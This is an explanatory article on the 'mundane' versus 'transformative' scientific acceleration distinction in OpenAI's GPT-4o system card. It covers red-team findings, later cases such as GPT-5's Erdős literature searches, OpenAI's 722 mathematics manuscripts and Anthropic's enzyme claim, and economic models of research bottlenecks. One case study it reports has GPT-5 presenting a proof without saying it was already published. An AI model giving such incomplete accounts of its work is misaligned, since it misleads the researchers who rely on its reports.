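# "Mundane" and "transformative" scientific acceleration in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card

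## What the GPT-4o system card says about accelerating science

The GPT-4o system card, OpenAI's August 2024 report on the model, describes two ways AI could speed up research. "Mundane scientific acceleration" means helping scientists do routine tasks faster. "Transformative scientific acceleration" means removing bottlenecks in work that depends on intelligence, such as devising theories. The card mentions both in a single sentence and does not include measurements of either.

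OpenAI calls GPT-4o an omni model, meaning that one neural network takes in any mix of text, audio, images and video, and produces text, audio and images. It matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, at half the price for developers. It could also hold a spoken conversation, with an average response time of 320 milliseconds.

The two terms come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Much of this 33-page card covers the risks of a model that talks and the results of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking catastrophic risks. Section 5, "Societal Impacts", presents case studies on emotional attachment to the model, health, science, and languages with little text on the internet. Section 5.3 covers science in about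 a page of text and two figures.

### The sentence and its two terms

OpenAI opens section 5.3 by suggesting that faster science "could be a crucial impact of AI", then distinguishes mundane from transformative acceleration. Mundane acceleration means "helping scientists do routine tasks faster". OpenAI gives no example of a routine task, but examples include converting a data file from one format to another, tidying a bibliography, and writing a short script to plot results. The scientist already knows how to do these things and would have done them anyway.

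Transformative acceleration comes about "by de-bottlenecking intelligence-driven tasks", and for this kind OpenAI does give examples: "information processing, writing new simulations, or devising new theories". Information processing, in a laboratory, might mean drawing conclusions from more papers or measurements than a research group can read. A simulation is a computer program that imitates some part of the world, a fluid or a cell or a climate, so that researchers can try things on the imitation first. Writing a new one takes a decision about which features of the real thing matter. Devising a theory means proposing an explanation that nobody has proposed before. What the three have in common, on OpenAI's description, is that progress waits on thinking. If a telescope produces images faster than astronomers can interpret them, the interpreting sets the pace, and a machine that interprets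 well would lift the limit. (Whether all three examples belong together is less obvious than the sentence makes it look.)

The sentence is about what omni models in general "could" do. OpenAI does not claim that GPT-4o had brought about either kind of acceleration, rank the two by likelihood, or say when either might arrive. The rest of the section describes what testers saw GPT-4o do.

### What the testers found

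The evidence comes from red teamers, testers who probe a model for abilities and failures before or around its release. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers between early March and late June 2024, including "several expert scientists" whose aim was to draw out the model's scientific capabilities. Testing with that aim shows what a model can do at its best, but not necessarily how often it fails. The red teamers also worked with successive snapshots of the model at different stages of training, and section 5.3 does not match findings to snapshots.

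The most favourable finding came from a red teamer who judged that GPT-4o could understand quantum physics at research level, and thought this "useful for a more intelligent brainstorming partner". The web version of the card prints part of the exchange, in which the red teamer asked the model to explain the idea and experimental setup of "Frustrated two-photon creation via interference", a paper by Herzog, Rarity, Weinfurter and Zeilinger. Certain crystals can turn one photon into a pair. If the same pair could arise along two indistinguishable paths, the two possibilities can cancel each other, and the pairs fail to appear. GPT-4o's answer explained this principle fluently.

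That is useful to a physicist learning an unfamiliar part of the field, but other people had already designed, carried out and published the experiment that GPT-4o explained. OpenAI trained the model on large crawls of the web up to October 2023, so GPT-4o may well have seen accounts of the experiment before. The remark about brainstorming goes beyond what the exchange shows, because a brainstorming partner has to offer ideas that are not yet in print. To support that remark, OpenAI relies on outside work, a 2024 paper by Gu and Krenn in which human experts evaluated research ideas generated by a language model.

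Red teamers also found that GPT-4o could use specialised scientific tools, including data formats, software libraries and programming languages built for a particular field. It learned some new tools "in context", meaning from material in the conversation, with no further training. OpenAI doesn't name the tools. Tool use is perhaps the finding closest to a scientist's daily work, since much research time goes into getting one program to read another's output, but the section has no information on how long such tasks took with or without the model.

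Much scientific knowledge is in figures, as OpenAI points out, and a model that reads only text misses it. GPT-4o could sometimes identify protein families from a picture of a structure and interpret contamination in bacterial growth. But it often made mistakes when extracting text from images, especially with scientific terms and nucleotide sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or RNA. A sequence with one wrong letter looks just like a correct one, so somebody has to check it against the original.

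GPT-4o made frequent errors on complex figures with several panels, and OpenAI gives an example under limitations. The figure came from a 2022 paper by Rupprecht, Lewis and Helmchen on astrocytes, a type of brain cell, in mice. One part showed how strongly the cells' activity correlated with paw movement and other variables at different time delays. The red teamer asked what one could conclude about paw movement. GPT-4o read off a peak of nearly 0.2 at a delay of about −3.7 seconds and concluded that changes in the cells tended to precede the movement by that interval. The paper's title, "Centripetal integration of past events by hippocampal astrocytes", suggests that the cells respond to what has already happened and that the model had the order backwards. A reader who did not know the field would have had little reason to doubt the answer, which came with a number and step-by-step reasoning.

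OpenAI nevertheless ends the discussion of images hopefully. It writes that even at this level of accuracy, the ability of such models to handle images is "enabling novel uses", and it cites a 2024 paper by Ghafarollahi and Buehler on designing metallic alloys, in which AI interprets simulation output. This is the closest the section comes to claiming that research has already changed, but the claim rests on other people's work and refers to "these models" as a group.

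All of this evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI does not report how many scientists took part, how many questions they asked or what share of the answers were right, so readers can't put numbers on "sometimes" and "frequent". Nobody measured how much time the model saved, either. The findings describe the model's abilities, which don't establish how much it accelerates research, since a model that explains a paper well could save its reader ten minutes or a week.

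Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI measures GPT-4o's abilities more exactly. For the health case study it ran 22 text-based evaluations. On one common set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 89.4%, against 78.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. For biological threats OpenAI ran a controlled comparison. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the help of the internet, GPT-4o, or a special version of GPT-4o that would not refuse dangerous requests, then compared their pass rates. A similar experiment that timed people on ordinary research tasks would have been a reasonable start on measuring mundane acceleration. The card's chapters on risk include scores for machine-learning research ability, but OpenAI does not connect them with section 5.3. For science it instead points to two newly published sets of test questions, LAB-Bench for biology research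 and SciAssess for the analysis of scientific literature. OpenAI expects these to help anticipate what such models will be able to do, but gives no GPT-4o score on either.

### Where the idea comes from

OpenAI cites one source for the sentence containing the two definitions, an essay by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. MIT Technology Review published the essay, "This is how AI will transform the way science gets done", in July 2023, according to Semafor's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt to launch AI science moonshot*. Inside the Next Transition's *Reimagining Science* (2023) quotes the sentence in which Schmidt looks forward to AI tools that will spare people "mindless and time-consuming labor" and help them invent and discover new things. OpenAI's definitions make a similar distinction between drudgery and discovery.

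The labels are probably OpenAI's own. Neither "mundane" nor "transformative" acceleration appears in the passages of Schmidt's essay that Inside the Next Transition reproduces, or in two longer summaries, CXOToday's *Climate Modeling and AI* and 21stcentech's *Conversations About AI*. Schmidt may still have used the words in parts of the essay that these sources leave out.

Schmidt's account of the stages of research is more concrete than anything in section 5.3. He keeps the usual order of the scientific method (background reading, hypothesis, experiment, analysis, conclusion) and argues that AI can change each step. CXOToday gives his examples. Tools such as PaperQA and Elicit already simplify literature reviews. AI can then help scientists consider more hypotheses and narrow them down sooner; scientists at Caltech used an AI model of fluid flow to design catheters that better prevent infection.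 In the laboratory, machines with hundreds of micropipettes can prepare samples day and night, so a team that used to run a handful of experiments can run a thousand. The most automated example is the "self-driving lab", in which a language model interprets the results, recommends the next experiment, orders the supplies and sets up the run overnight. 21stcentech adds that Schmidt expects humans to devise the experiments in such labs at first, and AIs later.

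Much of Schmidt's essay is about the physical work of running experiments. Processing more samples and running more experiments per night would speed up science even if the thinking stayed the same. OpenAI's sentence leaves this out, and its examples of transformative work all take place in a mind or on a computer. The omission is understandable in a report on a model that produces text, sound and pictures, but it means the definition covers a narrower range of research than Schmidt's essay does.

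The other citations in the passage are weaker evidence. To support the importance of faster science, OpenAI cites Schmidt again, along with "Planning for AGI and beyond", a 2023 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Earlier in the chapter, OpenAI cites the same post for economic effects and for the technological progress that would follow from faster science. The claim that acceleration matters therefore rests on the expectations of two technology executives. They may be right, but neither text is a study of how science speeds up.

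OpenAI then cites "Science, invention and economic growth", a 1974 article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg in *The Economic Journal*. The clause introducing the citation contains an editing error in both the PDF and the web page, where it reads "the role of invention in role of scientific discovery". It seems to mean that science and invention contribute to each other, so that faster progress in one would lead to faster progress in the other. OpenAI does not develop the idea.

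The only caution in the opening lines comes with the last of these references, a 2006 article by Atlas and Dando on "the dual-use dilemma for the life sciences". Research is dual-use when the same knowledge can serve a good purpose or a harmful one. OpenAI's own tests for biological risk, described elsewhere in the card, illustrate this, though OpenAI does not mention them here. GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how that rarely gets into papers. Some of that know-how would also help a well-intentioned biologist whose cultures keep dying. Schmidt, quoted by 21stcentech, warns that AI is a dangerous weapon in the wrong hands because it lets people do more with "less time, less education, less equipment".

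Schmidt also funds Future House, a nonprofit that is building an AI assistant for the laboratory and hopes to create an "AI scientist", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023). OpenAI cites WikiCrow, a Future House system for summarising scientific knowledge, at the start of the chapter on the acceleration of science. Four of WikiCrow's authors also worked on LAB-Bench. The works behind the passage are thus rather closely connected, and much of the literature comes from people who were building or funding the tools in question.

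### Reception

Early commentary on the card dealt with the voice feature and the risk evaluations, which OpenAI itself had emphasized. The company reported, for instance, that in rare cases the model had started to imitate the voice of the person talking to it, and that its written arguments were just persuasive enough to raise GPT-4o's overall risk rating from low to medium. No published discussion of the terms "mundane" and "transformative" has been found, and it is unclear whether OpenAI used them again in later system cards. In the card's conclusion, the company invited further work on "the use of omni models for scientific research and advancement", among other topics including emotional over-reliance, economic effects and scheming.

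## What the two terms mean, and cases that are hard to sort

OpenAI's two definitions combine two distinctions, the kind of task the AI helps with and the effect of its help. They pair routine tasks with saving time, and "intelligence-driven" tasks with removing bottlenecks, the steps that limit the pace of the whole process. But the kind of task often doesn't determine the effect.

### Four combinations

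Taken separately, the two questions give four combinations. OpenAI does not set them out, and its terms cover only two of them.

| Kind of task | The help saves time | The help removes a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A model turns a chemist's rough notes into a methods section (OpenAI's "mundane") | A model labels a million wildlife photographs that ecologists need before they can start their analysis (no name) |
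| Intelligence-driven | A model proposes a theory of dark matter that no detector can test for years (no name) | A model proves a conjecture that many other theorems assume (OpenAI's "transformative") |

Labelling the photographs is routine work, since any student can tell a zebra from a wildebeest. But a million photographs at ten seconds each take nearly 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the ecologists can't estimate the size of a herd until the labelling is done. A model that labels them overnight brings the result forward by more than a year. This is mundane acceleration if judged by the task, but it has an effect that OpenAI reserves for the transformative kind.

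Dark matter is the reverse case. Astronomers infer from its gravity that this unseen matter exists, and explaining it takes as much thought as anything in physics. But physicists already have more candidate theories than their detectors can test, so a new one, however clever, has to wait. If a model cut the time needed to devise a theory from a year to a week, physicists would not learn what dark matter is any sooner, unless the new theory happened to suggest a cheaper experiment.

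The same task can also be mundane or transformative depending on its scale. Labelling a few hundred photographs by machine saves the ecologists an afternoon. If they have a million, machine labelling removes a bottleneck that was holding up the whole project, though the work may then be delayed because there is only one statistician.

### Two ambiguities in the wording

OpenAI gives three examples of intelligence-driven work, and two of them can be routine. Much information processing is clerical, like removing duplicate records or averaging repeated measurements. A "new" simulation may be new only in its numbers. For example, a chemist who wants to see how a protein behaves at a higher temperature can change a few settings in a standard package and run it. Writing a new simulation can also be harder, as when a climate scientist has to represent clouds smaller than the model's grid and no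 package determines what to leave out. Only "devising new theories" is hard to read as routine, so the definition depends rather heavily on that example.

One way to separate the two kinds of task is to ask whether someone could write out the instructions beforehand. They could for sorting photographs but not for simplifying clouds, which seems right. But people tend to call a task routine once software does it reliably. In 1758 three French astronomers spent months calculating when Halley's comet would return, and a laptop can now do the calculation at once. If a task becomes routine as soon as AI masters it, then by definition AI can never bring about more than mundane acceleration. It makes more sense to judge a task by what it demanded of people before a machine could do it.

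The phrase "de-bottlenecking intelligence-driven tasks" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean that AI speeds up thinking tasks, so that theorists reach their theories sooner. It can also mean that science as a whole is short of intelligence and that AI ends the shortage. An AI that quickly produced theories of dark matter would speed up that task without ending a shortage of intelligence across science.

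The claim about a shortage depends on thinking being scarcer than instruments, samples, patients or money, and OpenAI does not argue that it is. This is plausible for pure mathematics, but much less so for a drug trial in which researchers have to wait five years to see who survives. The word "transformative" suggests that OpenAI had the shortage in mind, since otherwise the term would mean little more than mundane acceleration applied to harder work. But the phrase itself refers to tasks, and the rest of the passage doesn't make clear which meaning OpenAI intended.

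### Three notions that resemble the pair

"Transformative AI" is an older term than "transformative acceleration" and has a different test. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that precipitates a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or ...". This definition concerns only the effect on society, so AI could meet it by taking over office work and manufacturing without devising any scientific theories. Conversely, OpenAI's term can apply to a single field, so a model that removed the main obstacle in knot theory would be transformative for knot theorists but for hardly anyone else. The two terms are connected, because Karnofsky later argued that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress could be enough to bring about such a transition, though that would take acceleration across much of science.

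OpenAI later used a different scale, which ranks results by size. In a November 2025 post, "AI progress and recommendations", it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. These sizes don't correspond to mundane and transformative acceleration. Mundane acceleration need not produce a discovery, and a large discovery could come from a person studying a million labelled photographs rather than from clever work by the AI.

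Google DeepMind's essay "A new golden age of discovery", from November 2024, comes closest to the bottleneck half of OpenAI's distinction. It lists five opportunities for AI in science, each answering to something that holds scientists back:

- knowledge, where the literature has outgrown what anyone can read;
- data, where useful datasets are missing or lack annotation;
- experiments, which are often slow and expensive;
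- models of complex systems, such as the weather, whose parts interact in too many ways for simpler methods;
- solutions to problems with an enormous number of possible answers, such as the design of a molecule.

The list groups routine work with clever work. It includes both annotating a dataset and modelling a complex system, because either can hold up a project. It therefore has a place for the wildlife photographs, which fit neither of OpenAI's two terms, and for slow experiments, which Schmidt's essay also covers.

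### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the protein. Biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does. Finding it by experiment, for example by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it, can take months or years, and some proteins never form a usable crystal. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

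AlphaFold relied heavily on human work. Engineers built it specifically to predict protein structures, and it learned from structures that experimenters had worked out one at a time. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to that narrow, specialised source of data, which took decades to collect. There was also an unusually good way to check its predictions. In a recurring competition called CASP, organisers hand out protein sequences whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published, then compare the entries with the real structures. In 2020 most of AlphaFold's predictions came close to experimental accuracy. The program also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, so biologists know where to be careful.

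"Transformative" fits AlphaFold best because many researchers no longer had to wait for a protein structure. The fit is imperfect because the shortage was mostly of laboratory time, and the laboratory work, though highly skilled, followed established methods. But predicting structures was an intelligence-driven problem that theorists had failed to solve for about fifty years. AlphaFold solved it and so replaced a lot of slow measurement, though it did not supply a theory of how proteins fold, which a reader of OpenAI's three examples might have expected.

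### GPT-5 and the mathematical literature

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before and had made progress on another eleven. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists these problems, which were posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

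A month later OpenAI and outside scientists published a collection of case studies, "Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5". It has a chapter on literature search and describes the Erdős work as literature search. GPT-5 looked for papers that answered a stated question. Mathematicians chose the questions, read what it found and decided whether each paper contained the answer. Checking a reference is much easier than checking a new proof, though not foolproof. In one case study, presented as a cautionary tale, GPT-5 supplied a proof without mentioning that it was already in the literature.

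This is mundane acceleration, but it is still valuable. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao sees speeding up such tedious work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics. Still, the task was not wholly routine. The searches help most where keyword searches fail because the relevant papers are scattered or use inconsistent terminology. In those cases, someone has to recognize that a theorem answers a question stated in different terms.

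The effect was also larger than a few saved hours, because when somebody has already solved a problem, all that remains is to find the paper. Finding it may spare a mathematician a year of proving the result again. The confusion over Weil's post arose partly because "found a solution" can describe either a literature search or a new proof, and either would move a problem from open to solved on Bloom's list.

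### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 looks like a much clearer case, since few tasks are more intelligence-driven than proving an open theorem. An unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

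It is less clear how much people contributed. OpenAI selected the results and consulted a panel of mathematicians, which has not endorsed them. But several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

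About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, as Infobae reports from OpenAI's repository. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with catching the mistakes, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones,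 and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from what the code states, but people still have to check that the code states what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

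Someone also has to understand the result. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Michael Douglas of Harvard, quoted by Infobae, is far more enthusiastic and thinks the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

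Whether the release counts as mundane or transformative depends on what "de-bottlenecking" means. If it means doing hard thinking faster, the release is transformative wherever the proofs are sound, and OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" for 2026 looks too modest. Calling it transformative is premature if the term means that scarce resources no longer limit mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians can build on a theorem only after they trust it, and they usually want to know why it is true. So far, the manuscripts have created more work for the people who check them.

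### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new biological system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and its DNA contains a distinctive run of repeats. In viruses that infect bacteria, Claude found a similar-looking run beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

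Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and asked for interesting new examples. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, then searched for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed the repeats, investigated them and filed a report for people to review. Scripps News reports that, according to Anthropic, this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The enzyme was already known. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, says the apparent novelty is the arrangement of the repeats and a neighbouring gene around it.

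The laboratory evidence so far is slim. The team reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on an infected bacterium and saw that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, then saw small RNAs again after putting the repeats into *E. coli*, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. The work has not been peer reviewed.

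Who found it first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding". He thinks the overlap goes beyond two groups happening to work on related proteins. He had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into his private Claude account, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately, and says he could not prove that it did. He thinks information about the research may somehow have entered Claude's training, but he finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous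 discovery" suggests.

Anthropic justifies the work by pointing to a bottleneck in searching genetic databases. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. Experts can spot these, but they can't read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that agents can "alleviate this bottleneck". If so, the task is a bit like the wildlife photographs example, with the important difference that nobody had told the agents what to look for. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, speaking to CNN, called that "a real shift" from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin was less impressed, and described such tools as "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

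On present evidence, the enzyme search was routine bulk work that had become a bottleneck, plus one observation that a biologist would have been pleased to make. Mestre's account could reduce the credit the agents deserve even for that. If scientists steered the agents more closely than Anthropic's wording implies, the judgement was partly the scientists'. If his drafts had reached the model, the episode would look more like GPT-5's literature searches, except that the literature was unpublished. In any case, calling the search transformative would require experiments to find out what the system does. In Sudre's experience, most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

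## How much faster science gets when one kind of work speeds up

Halving the time a scientist spends on one task rarely halves the time the whole project takes. The gain depends on how long the task originally took and on whether the help changes anything else about the project. This is true of all four combinations of task and effect, and the simplest case has a formula.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-month project

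Computer engineers use Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. If that part takes up a share f of the total time and becomes S times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

The denominator is the new total time as a share of the old. It is the sum of the part that stays the same (1 − f) and the part that shrinks (f/S). However large S becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). If a task takes up a fifth of the total time, eliminating it makes the whole only 1.25 times as fast.

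Take an invented research project that lasts ten months, with 4 months of routine work, 2 of thinking and 4 of experiments.

| Change | Routine work (months) | Thinking (months) | Experiments (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1x |
| Routine work twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.25x |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 8.02 | about 1.25x |
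| Both | 2 | 0.02 | 4 | 6.02 | 1.66x |
| Both, and half the experiments | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 4.02 | 2.49x |

A fairly ordinary tool for routine work shortens this project as much as a superhuman thinker does, because the project started with twice as much routine work as thinking. Using both shortens it further, but experiments then take up four months, two-thirds of the remaining time, and the project cannot get shorter than that however much the other work speeds up.

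In the last row, better thinking also saves time on work that the AI doesn't do. For example, a good simulation might show that half the planned experiments would test hypotheses that can't be right. To transform an experimental science, AI has to replace or redirect some of the other work in this way, because faster thinking alone saves at most the two months the thinking took.

The formula holds only if the steps follow one another and the plan of work stays the same. If the researchers did the routine work while the experiments were running, the project would take six months, and doing the routine work twice as fast would save no time. Researchers may also spend the time they save on extra analyses, which improves the study without finishing it sooner.

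The formula also applies to the length of one project, but a laboratory may care more about how many projects it completes. If technicians run the experiments, the AI cuts the researchers' own work from six months per project to about two. The researchers could then take on nearly three times as many projects, provided the laboratory had room for the extra experiments.

### Moving money to the slow tasks

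A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, allows for this in a model of research that he published as *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research in any field as a large set of tasks. Machines, from microscopes to AI, do some of them and people do the rest, and the laboratory divides a fixed budget between the two so as to make the fastest progress. His starting equation is

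rate of progress = ζ Z^φ × [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart condition, and r(j) is the output at task j. The term in square brackets is an average over all the tasks. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ. If θ were 1, the bracket would be an ordinary average, and strong work on one task could make up for poor work on others. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more. At θ = −1, the bracket is a harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows a millionfold, their harmonic mean rises to just under 2.

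Jones mostly sets θ to −1, which is about the median of the values he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so −1 is a reasonable guess for AI rather than a measurement.

In his main examples, machines account for a third of research spending and do half of the tasks. With those values and θ at −1, his general formula for the speed-up reduces to

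speed-up = 9 / ( (2 − ρ)/√λ + 2ρ )²

Here λ is the factor by which the machines' productivity rises, and ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If nothing changes, λ, ρ and the speed-up all equal 1.

If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5x for removing a third of the work. The rest of the speedup comes from the third of the budget that used to go to machines, which the laboratory can now spend on people, buying 1.5 times as much human work. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks and other equipment, such as telescopes and centrifuges, doesn't improve, the limit falls to 1.44x.

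Having machines take over human tasks makes a much bigger difference, provided the machines also become more productive. If they took over every human task at their present productivity, the gain would again be 2.25x. Infinitely productive machines would give a gain of 4x if they took over a quarter of the human tasks and 225x if they took over 90%. Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at 10x, because growth rose by roughly 10 to 20 times with the industrial revolution. To reach 10x, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it took over 60%, it would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, only about ten times.

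In this model, therefore, speeding up many kinds of work matters more than speeding up one kind enormously, and Jones finds some support for that in the history of research tools. Inverting the matrix for one big-data regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. AlphaFold is a more recent case. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", but drug design has plainly not advanced by a comparable amount.

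These examples are weaker evidence about a general AI. A sufficiently general system could move on to the next thing holding up an economist, which a computer that inverts matrices can't do. Jones thinks superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

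Even a modest gain would be worth having. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times what they are today. The actual gain will probably be smaller than the formula gives, because the formula describes the initial jump and later progress may slow as researchers use up the easier ideas. The wider economy also has bottlenecks, so rapid progress in a few fields may not raise total output by much.

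### When better ideas mean fewer experiments

Jones's tasks all remain necessary, however good the ideas become, so his model has no obvious place for the last row of the table, where good thinking makes half the experiments unnecessary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, come closer to it. They divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

scientific productivity = α × β × γ × δ

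The example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The first term, α, is the chance that the team comes up with a research question in a given period. The second, β, reflects how readily it finds a promising idea by combining existing ones. The third, γ, is the chance that a molecule it picks for testing works, and the fourth, δ, is the number of tests each scientist can run.

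If each test has a probability γ of succeeding, the average number of tests needed for a success is 1/γ. When one candidate in 50 works, the team can expect to run 50 tests. An AI model that improved the odds to one in five would cut that to five, even if each test took as long as before.

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold improvement at one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive, without the ceiling that Amdahl's law imposes. But the first three terms are probabilities of success, which can't exceed 100%, and a stage that hardly works lowers the productivity of the whole process. The model also treats a single test as decisive, although a molecule can bind perfectly and still be toxic to the patient.

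Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most with design. They borrow three conditions from Hassabis: the possibilities are too numerous to try one by one, the goal is clear, and there are enough data, real or simulated, to train a model. Predicting protein structure met all three, but a theoretical physicist looking for a new law of nature may have no relevant data.

Even where the conditions seem to hold, the candidates have to be good. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model for screening materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the materials it selected would bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A co-author replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Good predictions can also create more work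 at the next stage. After AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its output, according to a study by Cavalli that Agrawal and colleagues cite.

They also assume, rather than show, that human judgement will remain indispensable in research for about the next ten years. One of their own examples counts against this assumption. They present the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids, as a good illustration of the judgement that AI lacks. In early 2024, models such as GPT-4o struggled to score above 9%. By the end of that year an OpenAI system had scored 87.5%, and by January 2026 the best systems had reached 54.2% on a harder version where individual people average 60%. Solving puzzles is not the same as doing research, but it seems doubtful that the assumption will hold for ten years.

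### Whether intelligence can get round the other limits

The best-known optimistic account is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he takes bottlenecks seriously. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he says that an air force gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He wants people to ask, in the same way, what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

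Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would be heavily limited at first by other factors, such as the time it takes to build hardware and conduct biological experiments. It would gradually find ways round most of these limits, though never round the laws of physics. For example, a new method might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. He finds it equally implausible that such a country would transform the world at once or that it would add very little.

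That is a tenfold speed-up, which is Jones's threshold for transformative AI. On Jones's figures, millions of AI geniuses would not achieve it if more than half of the human tasks had to be done away from a computer. Amodei answers that his geniuses can act in the world as well as analyse it. His forecast therefore depends on AI that can get laboratory work done, which goes well beyond OpenAI's phrase "intelligence-driven tasks".

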